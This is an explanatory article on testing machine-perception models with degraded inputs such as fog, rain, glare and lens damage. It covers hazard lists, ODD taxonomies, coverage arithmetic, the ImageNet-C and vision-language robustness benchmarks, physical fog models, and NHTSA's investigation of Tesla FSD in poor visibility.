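# Generating degraded test inputs for machine perception and measuring what they cover

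## What degraded inputs are and what a test with them must show

A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data into a description of surrounding objects, including their types and positions. Driver-assistance systems, delivery robots and drones depend on such models. The data usually come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The models perform worse when the data carry less information. Fog lowers contrast, a raindrop on the lens blurs part of the picture, night leaves an image dark and noisy, and a loose connector can lose whole frames. These are examples of degradation, which is any change in the scene, sensor, processing or transmission that makes the input less informative. Engineers who want to know how a model will perform in bad weather before it is used on the road have to collect or generate degraded inputs, then measure how much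 of the range of relevant conditions those inputs cover. Both tasks are hard, largely because weather, light and dirt do not vary independently.

In an automated car, the perception software merges raw sensor data into a world model, typically containing a list of objects, and passes it to the software that plans the car's path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the possible errors in this list into errors of state, class and existence. A car's estimated speed may be too low (a state error), or a pedestrian may be classified as a cyclist (a class error). In an existence error, the list lacks a real pedestrian (a false negative) or contains one who isn't there (a false positive, or ghost object). Testers have to count both false negatives and false positives, because a model that reported a pedestrian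 everywhere would never miss one.

Degraded inputs can cause perception errors even when no part is broken. Hoss and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards in systems that work as built, which treats poor weather as a possible trigger. A trigger leads to an error only if the perception system has a matching weakness. Testers use degraded inputs to look for these combinations of trigger and weakness.

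### Why ordinary test accuracy says little about fog

Developers train a model on some labelled examples and hold out others to test it. The share of errors on the held-out examples is the test error. Developers want to know the generalisation error, which is the expected share of errors on any valid data. The test error estimates it well only if the held-out data resemble the data the model will receive later. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that held-out data usually don't fully represent future data. Tests on stored data also miss some problems that occur in live operation, such as data loss.

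A single accuracy figure can hide a model's complete failure in a rare condition. Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in fog, and a model detects 98% of those in clear air. If fog made no difference, the model would detect 98% overall. If it detected half of the pedestrians in fog, the overall figure would be 97.5%, and if it detected none of them, 97.0%. Complete failure in fog would therefore lower the overall figure by one percentage point, and retraining the model might change it by about as much. For fog combined with a wet lens, the set might contain ten pedestrians or none, and with none the overall figure would contain no information about that combination.

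Collecting more data of the same kind helps less than expected. Developers commonly make the held-out test set by splitting one collection of recordings, so it has the same gaps as the training data. If the crew did not record when it snowed, the system can score well without having been trained or tested on snow.

A tester also can't rely on a written specification, as they could with ordinary software, because nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The training set is the closest thing to a specification, and Hoss and colleagues report that the safety literature therefore considers perception testing incomplete in general. A tester can still list the conditions in which the model has to work and check them one by one.

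### Weather is not an attacker

Much research on the failures of machine-learning models concerns adversarial inputs. In the standard demonstration, someone alters a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and the model's answer changes completely. To calculate the alteration, the attacker takes the model *f*, the original image *x* and the correct answer *y*, and looks for a change *d*, smaller than some limit, that makes the error of *f*(*x* + *d*) against *y* as large as possible. Because *d* depends on *f*, a change that fools one model may not affect another. Attackers can also alter the scene itself, for instance by putting a printed patch on a road sign.

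A natural degradation, such as fog, does not depend on the model *f*. It turns an input *x* into *g*(*x*, *c*), where *c* is the conditions, such as the density of the fog or the position of the sun. Because nobody selects *c* to cause a mistake, it makes sense to ask how often each *c* occurs, and so how often the model will fail in a year of driving. Adversarial inputs have no comparable frequency unless one knows how many attackers there are and what they want.

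Attacks and fog also differ in whether the original label stays correct. An attacker's change is small by design, so the pedestrian is still visible and the label still holds. Dense fog can leave no trace of the pedestrian in the image, and then it is unclear what the model should have reported. For these reasons, good results against attacks are weak evidence about performance in fog, and vice versa. A tester can combine the two kinds of test by searching natural conditions for the worst fog or the worst angle of the sun. Every input in such a search could occur outdoors, but the share of failures among them is no longer an estimate of how often failures happen.

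### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system over this problem since October 2024. The system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints.com, reports that the agency opened the case after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The case also included three other crashes at the time.

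By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, there were nine crashes. NHTSA wrote in its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla had started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

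The agency then moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). This phase focuses on whether the system detects degradation and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests, and parts of it could serve as the outline of a test programme. NHTSA asked for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and the greatest at which it classifies one, in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, it asked for physical parameters such as fog density or visibility range. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the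 warning software's training, validation and test data, and for counts of correct and false alarms. Its definition of reduced visibility is narrower than degradation in general, because it covers only what the vehicle cannot clear for itself. NHTSA notes in a footnote that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness.

The agency also asked Tesla whether a list of public statements was accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. An ODD of "all conditions" has no boundary to test against, and it commits the maker to a system that works in any fog.

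Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), written after a crash on 13 October whose cause investigators had not established, describes the investigation as ongoing. As far as press coverage shows, by early December 2026 no reply had been published, there had been no recall, and the investigation was still open.

The case is good evidence that these failures happen on public roads, but it provides little evidence of how often. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found a defect. The nine crashes may be an undercount, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but calculating a failure rate for fog would require mileage split by visibility.

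Two different failures also occur in the file. The perception model misses the vehicle ahead, and the system fails to notice that its vision has become poor. A system could miss a great deal in fog and still be fairly safe if it reliably handed over control in time, so a tester needs degraded inputs for both functions and should score each function separately. Hoss and colleagues cite a United Nations regulation that already requires automated lane-keeping systems on motorways to be able to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range.

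### From a list of conditions to a failure rate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to answer questions like NHTSA's about a pedestrian-detection camera before any crash. This invented example uses only a few levels to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | cold, mild, hot | 3 |
| Precipitation | dry, rain, snow | 3 |
| Visibility | clear, fog | 2 |
| Light | high sun, low sun, night | 3 |
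| Lens | clean, wet | 2 |

A factor is one property of the conditions, and its levels are the values the tester distinguishes. A condition combines one level from each factor, such as "cold, dry, fog, low sun, clean lens". The five factors give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 conditions. Temperature is included because it helps determine whether rain or snow falls and changes what pedestrians wear, though it hardly alters the camera's picture directly.

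The test programme starts from this list, which the ODD may shorten. A manufacturer who declares that the system is not for use in snow keeps 72 conditions, but then has to show that the system recognises snow. Combinations that do not occur, such as snow in hot weather, are also removed.

Next, the tester needs inputs for the remaining conditions. The tester can wait for the weather and record it, add fog and droplets to clear pictures, or render the whole scene in a simulator.

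Every input also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, and the source of that answer is called the test oracle. Finding one is an old difficulty in machine learning, and Zhang and colleagues quote the remark that nobody would need to write machine learning programs if the correct answers were known. For a camera picture, the oracle is usually a person who draws a box around each pedestrian. When an engineer adds fog to a clear picture, the boxes from the clear picture still apply, which is a large part of the appeal of generating degraded inputs.

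Coverage is the share of a defined list of things to be tested that a test set contains. If the list is the 108 conditions, a set that includes 54 of them has 50% coverage. Coverage depends on the list, so the same pictures would have a different coverage if the tester had split fog into thin and dense. Even 100% coverage means only that each condition appears in at least one picture. If the model misses pedestrians in one of every ten pictures taken at night through a wet lens, and the set contains only one such picture, the model will most likely detect the pedestrians in it and the test will not reveal the problem.

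The last step is to estimate failure rates. Estimating the rate in operation requires a representative test set, in which conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation. A set with one picture for each of the 108 conditions is not representative. Half of its pictures show fog and a third show snow, whereas a car in a mild climate may meet fog in one hour out of a hundred, so a plain average over the set would not estimate that car's failure rate. A representative set, however, can contain many thousands of pictures and still lack rare conditions, including some in which the model may fail completely. A tester therefore generally needs full coverage to find weaknesses and real proportions to judge how much they matter.

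Real proportions would be easy to work out if the five factors varied independently, but they don't, and "dependent" can mean three things. First, factors can occur together. Rain wets the lens, so rain with a wet lens is far more common than the separate frequencies of the two would suggest. Second, factors can interact in their effect on the model. Droplets on the lens scatter a low sun across the picture, and the model may then miss more pedestrians than the separate effects of the wet lens and the low sun would add up to. Third, factors can be confounded in recorded data. If a crew recorded all its fog on cold mornings with a low sun, nobody can determine from those recordings alone how many of the missed pedestrians were due to the fog.

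## Listing the conditions that degrade a sensor's input

The pedestrian camera's five factors are an arbitrary selection, and a manufacturer who used them would have to explain why they leave out smoke, dust and scratches on the lens. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of different 640 × 480 greyscale pictures at about 10^739,811, far too many to list, so engineers list the causes of poor pictures instead. Even 100% coverage of that list gives no information about a factor missing from it.

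### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a safety procedure that originated in the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts, name the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For a pipe, "no flow" might mean a blockage. Experts then work out the consequences of each deviation.

Zendel and colleagues applied the procedure to computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything in this flow that causes information to be lost. They divided the flow into seven locations with 52 parameters in all, and used 17 guide words, ten of them added or adapted for space and time. Pairing every parameter with every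 guide word gave 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location and compared their results. After a year they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

Some entries are obvious, such as a light source that is brighter than expected and overexposes the picture. Others would be easy to miss. In the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" applied to the number of light sources leads to too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that rely on them. "Where else" applied to the aperture leads to reflections between the lenses, and the algorithm may mistake the resulting ghost image for an object.

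In the pedestrian camera example, transparency is one of the medium's five parameters. "Less" transparency gives fog, which the example already includes. "Spatially aperiodic" transparency adds a new condition, a bank of fog that hides one side of the road. An analyst can still leave a combination blank, but only after deciding that it means nothing.

The checklist can also reveal gaps in existing test data. For stereo vision, which calculates distance from two cameras, six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. They ruled out 552 and could not decide on 106 from the pictures alone. They looked for the 289 hazards in three well-known datasets. KITTI, recorded on real roads, contained the most, 76 (26%). All three lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources together, although the experts had included rain, fog and snow in the task.

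To test whether the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues outlined them in the pictures and ran six stereo algorithms. For every dataset and algorithm, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole picture. In randomly placed boxes of the same size, the error rate was about the same as over the whole picture. This is decent evidence that the listed hazards are difficult, but it can't show that the list is complete. Zendel and colleagues did not consider it final, and a later dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, reports more than 1,000 entries. Each entry starts from a single parameter, so fog and a wet lens are listed separately and their combination is generally missing.

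### Taxonomies of the operating conditions

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions for automated driving and a format that manufacturers can use to define an ODD with it. The standard developed from BSI's *PAS 1883*, a British specification of 2020. The taxonomy has three main branches: scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). These branches describe the world around the vehicle, so a scratched lens or an ageing sensor doesn't fit naturally into any of them. The standard also excludes test procedures for its attributes.

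ISO 34503 is written for people to read. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 so that software could read and exchange ODDs too. OpenODD provides a data model, several file formats and rules for including or excluding conditions. Software can automatically check a definition written in such a format. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) encodes the ISO taxonomy in a configuration language that rejects values outside a permitted range. This format can also hold conditional rules, such as a minimum lane width where there are trucks, and could hold probabilities.

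In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM wrote that the taxonomy can never be exhaustive, because nobody can specify every aspect of the open world beforehand. But an ODD written with the taxonomy can and should be complete relative to it, placing every attribute either inside or outside its boundary. If the taxonomy includes snow, software can check whether an engineer forgot to decide if snow is inside the boundary.

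A restrictive ODD includes only the conditions the manufacturer lists, whereas a permissive ODD includes every condition the manufacturer doesn't exclude. If an engineer overlooks airborne dust, a restrictive ODD leaves it out, so the system should not operate in dust. A permissive ODD includes it, so the manufacturer is responsible for a condition it may never have tested.

### The camera's noise factors

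Reliability engineers use a parameter diagram to set a system's intended output against everything that makes the real output deviate. They call these disturbances noise factors, a term that includes scratches as well as electronic noise, and sort them into five standard groups:

- Piece-to-piece variation consists of differences between cameras of the same design, such as a sensor slightly out of line with its lens.
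- Change over time includes ageing electronics and a mounting that has worked loose.
- Usage includes scratches, dirt and a sensor that someone has put back in the wrong position.
- Environment refers to outside conditions, such as temperature and light.
- System interactions come from the rest of the vehicle, for instance an unstable power supply or a curved windshield.

*A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020) applies the diagram to lidar and identifies 16 factors. For each factor, it marks which outputs are disturbed: the measured intensity, the light's travel time, the angle of emission or the position of the resulting point. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) does the same for cameras and identifies 30. An engineer can also search for omissions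 by taking each output in turn and looking for further causes of error. But the diagram supplies only the groups, so experts have to think of the factors themselves, and nothing in the diagram reveals a factor they have overlooked.

### The York grids

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues at the University of York and two other British universities turned the camera diagram into a list of conditions in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025). This position paper contains no experiments, and its expert consultation is illustrative.

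They started from the 30 camera factors and dropped those that affect only the frame rate or cause lost frames, because these do not change what a picture shows. Someone testing a system that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame would have to put them back. The published table has 22 factors, each with two or three states. For example, a power supply is normal or not, and windshield distortion is normal, low or high. They then listed the combinations of states for each group in a grid.

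| Group | Factors, with number of states | All combinations | Rows in grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece | alignment 2, fabrication 3, lens shape and purity 3, dark current 2, image processing 2 | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics 2, lens degradation 3, vibration of mounting 2, pollutant ingress 3 | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | misplacement 2, impact 2, contaminants 2, obstructions 3, scratches 3, vehicle dynamics 2 | 144 | 108 |
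| Environment | saturation or depletion 2, extreme temperature 3, low light 2 | 12 | 12 |
| System interactions | attacks 2, windshield distortion 3, power supply 2, electromagnetic interference 2 | 24 | 24 |

Each row is meant to become part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, the system must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in the first row of the usage grid, which are all normal.

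The five grids have 72 + 36 + 108 + 12 + 24 = 252 rows. A row in the usage grid fixes the six usage factors and leaves the other 16 open. If a tester sets those to normal, no test combines degradations from two groups. Crossing the groups would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 rows. At one picture per second, covering each row once would take two and a half years. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave this problem to future work, in which they want to select the most critical conditions.

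The 22 factors form 231 pairs, of which only 40 lie within a group. The York grids omit the other 191, including the pair of camera obstruction (usage) and windshield distortion (system interactions). Li and colleagues, whose work the grids build on, had applied both to camera data and found that the loss of performance differed from the sum of the separate losses, which showed that the two factors interact. Pairwise coverage, which requires only that every pair of levels occurs in at least one test, would include this combination with far fewer than 80.6 million tests.

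Dependencies between groups are also lost. The factor table has a column for dependencies, with four notes on co-occurrence. Three link factors within the usage group. Impact and vehicle dynamics each co-occur with misplacement of the sensor, and scratches co-occur with obstructions. The fourth links misplacement to vibration of the mounting, which belongs to the group for change over time. No row contains both factors, so no grid built within a group can express that they co-occur.

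Even within the usage group, it isn't clear how "co-occurrence" should affect the grid. Shahbeigi and colleagues removed 36 of the 144 combinations but do not state which rule they used. A rule against impact without misplacement would remove exactly that many. If all three notes were strict rules that the first-named factor never occurs without the other, only 70 rows would remain. Those rules would also exclude rows printed in the paper, which include a scratch without an obstruction and altered dynamics without misplacement. "Often together" describes frequency, and deleting rows is the wrong way to represent it, because a lens can be scratched but otherwise unobstructed.

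### Finding what a list lacks

Because the three methods have different starting points, comparing their results is an easy way to find omissions. The York table has no row for rain, fog or snow, so it misses two of the pedestrian camera's five factors, precipitation and visibility. Comparing the table with ISO 34503, or with the weather row in the lidar diagram, would reveal the gap. The camera list leaves out surface reflections that produce ghost objects, on the grounds that they are corner cases, but CV-HAZOP includes a nearby reflecting surface whose mirrored scene the algorithm mistakes for a real one. The pedestrian camera's designers could also consider scratches, misalignment and electromagnetic interference, which are in the York table.

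Two teams that list factors separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 factors and the other 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all factors, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For hazards the estimate is probably too low, because both teams find the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones.

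Experts with similar training may overlook the same conditions, so their lists need to be checked against events on the road. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation written with Volkswagen, combined expert workshops with the automatic reconstruction of disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends during a test drive. If no entry on the list explains a disengagement, the list may be missing a factor, though test drives can only reveal conditions that the vehicles met. Zhu also treats interactions between environmental factors as a separate type of difficult condition, alongside a factor's presence or absence and its behaviour.

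*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* notes that each visual effect newly identified for the CV-HAZOP list requires additional test images.

### One blur, several causes

Lists can also contain entries that look like duplicates but aren't, or entries that look complete because one word covers several factors. "Blur," for example, can refer to different effects. An out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance, motion blur depends on how fast things move while the shutter is open, and noise-reduction software often blurs the whole picture evenly. The results may look similarly soft to a person, but a model that copes with one kind of blur can fail on another.

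*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, by Becker, Weiss and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB (2026), classifies every degradation by its cause and its visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and its optics, processing (which includes compression), and transmission or other system faults. The eleven effects include noise, blur, occlusion and changes in illumination. The paper condenses the 44 possible pairs into twelve groups. A tester can go through the pairs, much like the cells of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and check whether a pair with no listed degradation is impossible or was forgotten.

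A condition's cause matters especially when the condition depends on another. Motion blur gets worse at night if the camera lengthens its exposure, while a badly focused lens blurs the image in daylight too. A tester who lists only "blur" cannot represent the link between motion blur and darkness.

Becker and colleagues use "causal" to refer only to where in the imaging process a degradation arises, and they do not estimate how much each cause contributes to a model's errors. They assign each degradation one dominant source and one dominant effect, which they describe as a convention for mixed cases. Rain on the pedestrian camera's lens is a mixed case because it comes from the environment but sits on the optics, and it blurs part of the picture and hides another part. Their benchmark applies degradations one at a time, so the taxonomy helps name factors but not combine them. They also measured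 the strength of each degradation, because the same severity number can produce very different pictures in different software.

### Cutting a factor into levels

Temperature, fog density and daylight vary continuously, but a grid needs a limited number of levels. For fog, a tester might use visibility in metres and then decide where to divide the scale. The limits of the ODD are obvious places to divide it, because the system has to behave differently on either side. Using weather services' definitions makes it easier to look up how often each level occurs. A tester can also measure the model's performance at many visibilities and use narrower levels where performance falls steeply, though that range may shift when the developers retrain the model.

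Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest grading lens scratches by their effect, as visually insignificant, tolerable for the AI, or impairing object detection. These levels are easy to understand but partly circular, because the tester must already know how a scratch affects the model to assign its level. The same scratch could also be "low" for one model and "high" for another. A scratch's width, depth and position on the lens would take more work to record, but they would stay the same for every model.

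Levels that are too coarse hide failures. Suppose the pedestrian camera misses 2% of pedestrians in thin fog and 60% in dense fog, but the tester groups both under a single level called "fog". If nine in ten of the test pictures show thin fog, the measured miss rate is 7.8%. On a route with equal amounts of thin and dense fog, the miss rate would be 31%. A test set with only thin fog would give a miss rate of 2% and still count as full coverage of the level.

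In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri used a simulator to measure how far ahead a camera could detect a vehicle. The range was 204.8 metres in full sun and 135.0 metres at night without any light source. They took a minimum of 150 metres at 130 km/h from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, and concluded that the operational design domain should exclude night. But dusk and lit streets fall between these two light levels, and two measurements are not enough to find the level at which the range drops below 150 metres. With a lidar added, the range at night was 193.4 metres, so a division between light levels that matters for one set of sensors may not matter for another.

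The method of generating inputs can also limit the levels. The rain model that Chan and colleagues used for lidar rests on data valid only up to 7 millimetres per hour, which is the rate they simulated. A level called "rain" generated with their model would therefore include no heavier rain.

Doubling the number of levels for each of the pedestrian camera's five factors would increase the number of conditions to test from 108 to 108 × 2⁵ = 3,456. The cuts between levels also affect which combinations can occur. Snow in "mild" weather is practically impossible if "mild" begins at 10 °C, but common if it begins at 0 °C. A tester who stores the measured temperature and visibility with every picture, not just the level names, can move the cuts later without collecting the pictures again.

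## Producing degraded inputs with image operations and physical models

A tester with a list of conditions needs pictures of each one, and the cheapest way to get them is to alter existing pictures. A program can darken or blur a labelled photograph of a street on a clear day, or cover it with white streaks. Simple image operations change the pixel values until the result looks about right. Physical models calculate how fog or low light changes the signal between the scene and the image file. They need more information, such as the distance to every object.

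### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known set of image operations, ImageNet-C. They started with the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which a model has to name the object in each photograph. They altered these with 15 operations, which they call corruptions, at five severities each, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

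Three of the operations add noise. Gaussian noise changes each pixel by a random amount, shot noise imitates the irregular arrival of light, and impulse noise overwrites scattered pixels, as bit errors would. Four add the blur caused by poor focus, frosted glass, camera movement or a fast approach to the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group contains changes in contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, the results vary even at the same severity, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noise pictures contain a little compression.

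The 15 operations are meant only for testing. A developer who tuned a model on them would overestimate how well it copes with new degradations, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more for tuning. One of these, spatter, imitates rain or mud on the lens. It is the closest match to the pedestrian camera's wet lens, but it doesn't count towards the benchmark's score.

To calculate the score, a tester adds up the model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption *c*, then divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier:

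CE(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] / [*A*(1, *c*) + … + *A*(5, *c*)]

Here *E* is the model's error rate and *A* is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. If a model's error rates in fog were 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's were 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the model's corruption error for fog would be 250 / 350, or 71%. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7%, with corruption errors of 66% for fog and 89% for frosted glass.

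A model can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all pictures, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative version, subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, which means that degradation raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 made far fewer errors overall.

The mCE is useful for ranking models, but it gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, however often they occur. Good results with JPEG compression can offset bad ones in fog, so someone testing the pedestrian camera would learn more from the result for each corruption. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. Small differences between published values may therefore not reflect real differences between models.

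### Degraded pictures and vision-language models

Recent benchmarks apply similar operations to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with 49 operations. Forty-two operations had three severities and seven were either on or off, giving 133 settings. The questions came from the existing sets MMBench, where the answer usually depends on what is visible, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

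How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much models' scores fell. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, whereas mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Most mild settings lowered scores by a point or less, but each model lost between 26 and 34 points on at least one setting. The largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion, not weather. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded operations did at their highest severity.

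A program that adds fog to a picture may also resize it, and the tester would then attribute the losses from resampling to the fog. Running the clean pictures through the same program with the fog set to zero would reveal those losses.

Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean pictures and 24.4% with none. Because the pictures added only about seven percentage points, degrading them could do little damage, and this model's average score across the 133 degradation settings was slightly higher than its score with clean pictures.

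*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark, Bench-C, from 4,000 questions about pictures. The researchers ran three small models on degraded versions of the pictures, kept only the questions for which every model's answer changed with severity, and then selected a varied set. Each of the 849 remaining questions is paired with 19 corruptions at five severities, which gives 80,655 degraded cases. Because they chose questions for their sensitivity, the share of wrong answers is a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary questions.

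They then tested 13 models and recorded the probability each assigned to every possible answer. Mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy while lowering the probability it assigned to its answers. A pedestrian detector can similarly deteriorate unnoticed. If it reports every object with a confidence above 0.5, and fog lowers its confidence in a pedestrian from 0.95 to 0.52, the number of missed pedestrians stays the same. A tester who stores the confidence values would see the decline before the detector misses a pedestrian.

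### Fog in a camera picture

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. The standard model describes both effects for each pixel:

*I* = *J* *t* + *A* (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

*J* is the brightness in clear air, *I* is the brightness in fog, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, and *d* is the distance to the object the pixel shows. The coefficient *β* measures how dense the fog is. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

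With *β* = 0.03 per metre, *t* is about 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.22 at 50 metres. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the fog has a brightness of 0.8, and a pedestrian in a dark coat (0.1) stands just in front of a wall (0.5). In clear air, the coat and wall differ by 0.4. At 20 metres they appear as 0.42 and 0.64, a difference of 0.22. At 50 metres they appear as 0.64 and 0.73, a difference of 0.09. At 100 metres *t* falls to 0.05, the value usually used to define the limit of visibility, so a tester can report this fog as "100 metres visibility". NHTSA asked Tesla for physical parameters of this kind.

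The fog in ImageNet-C has no such parameter. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud textures. The fog layer does not depend on distance, so a person 10 metres away loses about as much contrast as a building 200 metres away. In the physical model with *β* = 0.03, the person would keep 74% of the contrast and the building 0.2%. A detector might therefore miss nearby pedestrians in ImageNet-C fog that it would find easily in real fog, or pass the ImageNet-C test and still miss distant pedestrians in real fog.

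The physical model needs a distance for every pixel, which most photographs lack. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the distances from three-dimensional reconstructions of rooms. A road tester could use lidar or two cameras, but errors in the distances put the wrong amount of fog along a pedestrian's outline. The equation usually uses a single *β* and a single *A* for the whole picture, and in that form it can't produce a fog bank. At night, the light in the fog comes from headlights and street lamps and is brightest near them. A single *A* is therefore also wrong for the 18 of the pedestrian camera's 108 conditions that combine fog with night.

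### Fog in lidar data

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, so fog multiplies the power returned from an object at distance *R* by exp(−2*αR*), where *α* has the same role as *β* above. If *α* is 0.03 per metre and the object is 50 metres away, the returned power is 5% of what it would be in clear air. Fog also scatters some light directly back to the sensor, which may register it as an object.

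In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) simulate both effects on recordings made in clear weather. For each recorded point, their program calculates how strong the object's return would be in fog, then finds the strongest return from the droplets between the sensor and the object, in steps of 10 centimetres. If the object's return is stronger, the point stays in place and only its intensity falls. If the droplets' return is stronger, the program moves the point to the distance of the droplets, so the object disappears from that beam. In one of their examples, thick fog hides a solid object 30 metres away. The program also multiplies the distance of each false return by a random factor between a half and two, because the false points would otherwise form a perfect circle around the car.

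Real dense fog produces a similar pattern. On one road, the sensor recorded few false points towards a hill on the left and many towards open space on the right, because a nearby solid object reflects more light than the droplets do.

The program can only dim or move recorded points. A beam that hit nothing in clear weather, such as one aimed at the sky, left no point, so the program cannot give it a false return. The program also keeps every point, although a real sensor would lose the weakest returns. It assumes the same reflectivity for all objects, so only the recorded intensity distinguishes a black coat from a road sign.

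Hahner and colleagues also simplify by calculating the light scattered back from visibility alone, although two fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaces this value with one from Mie theory, which calculates how spheres of a given size scatter light. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, the new value produced more false points and lowered car detection accuracy by about 10%. In moderate fog, the two methods gave comparable results. Testers can therefore probably rely on visibility alone for moderate fog, but doing so for dense fog may give results that are too favourable.

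### Rain, snow and a wet lens

Raindrops appear as streaks because they fall while the shutter is open. A drop 2 millimetres wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it falls 65 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a streak 2 metres away is 1 pixel wide and about 33 pixels long. At 20 metres it is a tenth of a pixel wide and 3 pixels long, too small to make out. A rain model can therefore draw nearby drops one by one and treat distant rain as thin fog.

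The streaks are also faint. A falling drop covers any one point on its path for about 0.3 milliseconds, or 3% of the exposure, and the background supplies the rest of the light. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 30 milliseconds at night, the streaks become three times as long and about a third as strong. A program that pastes the same white streaks onto day and night pictures does not reproduce this change.

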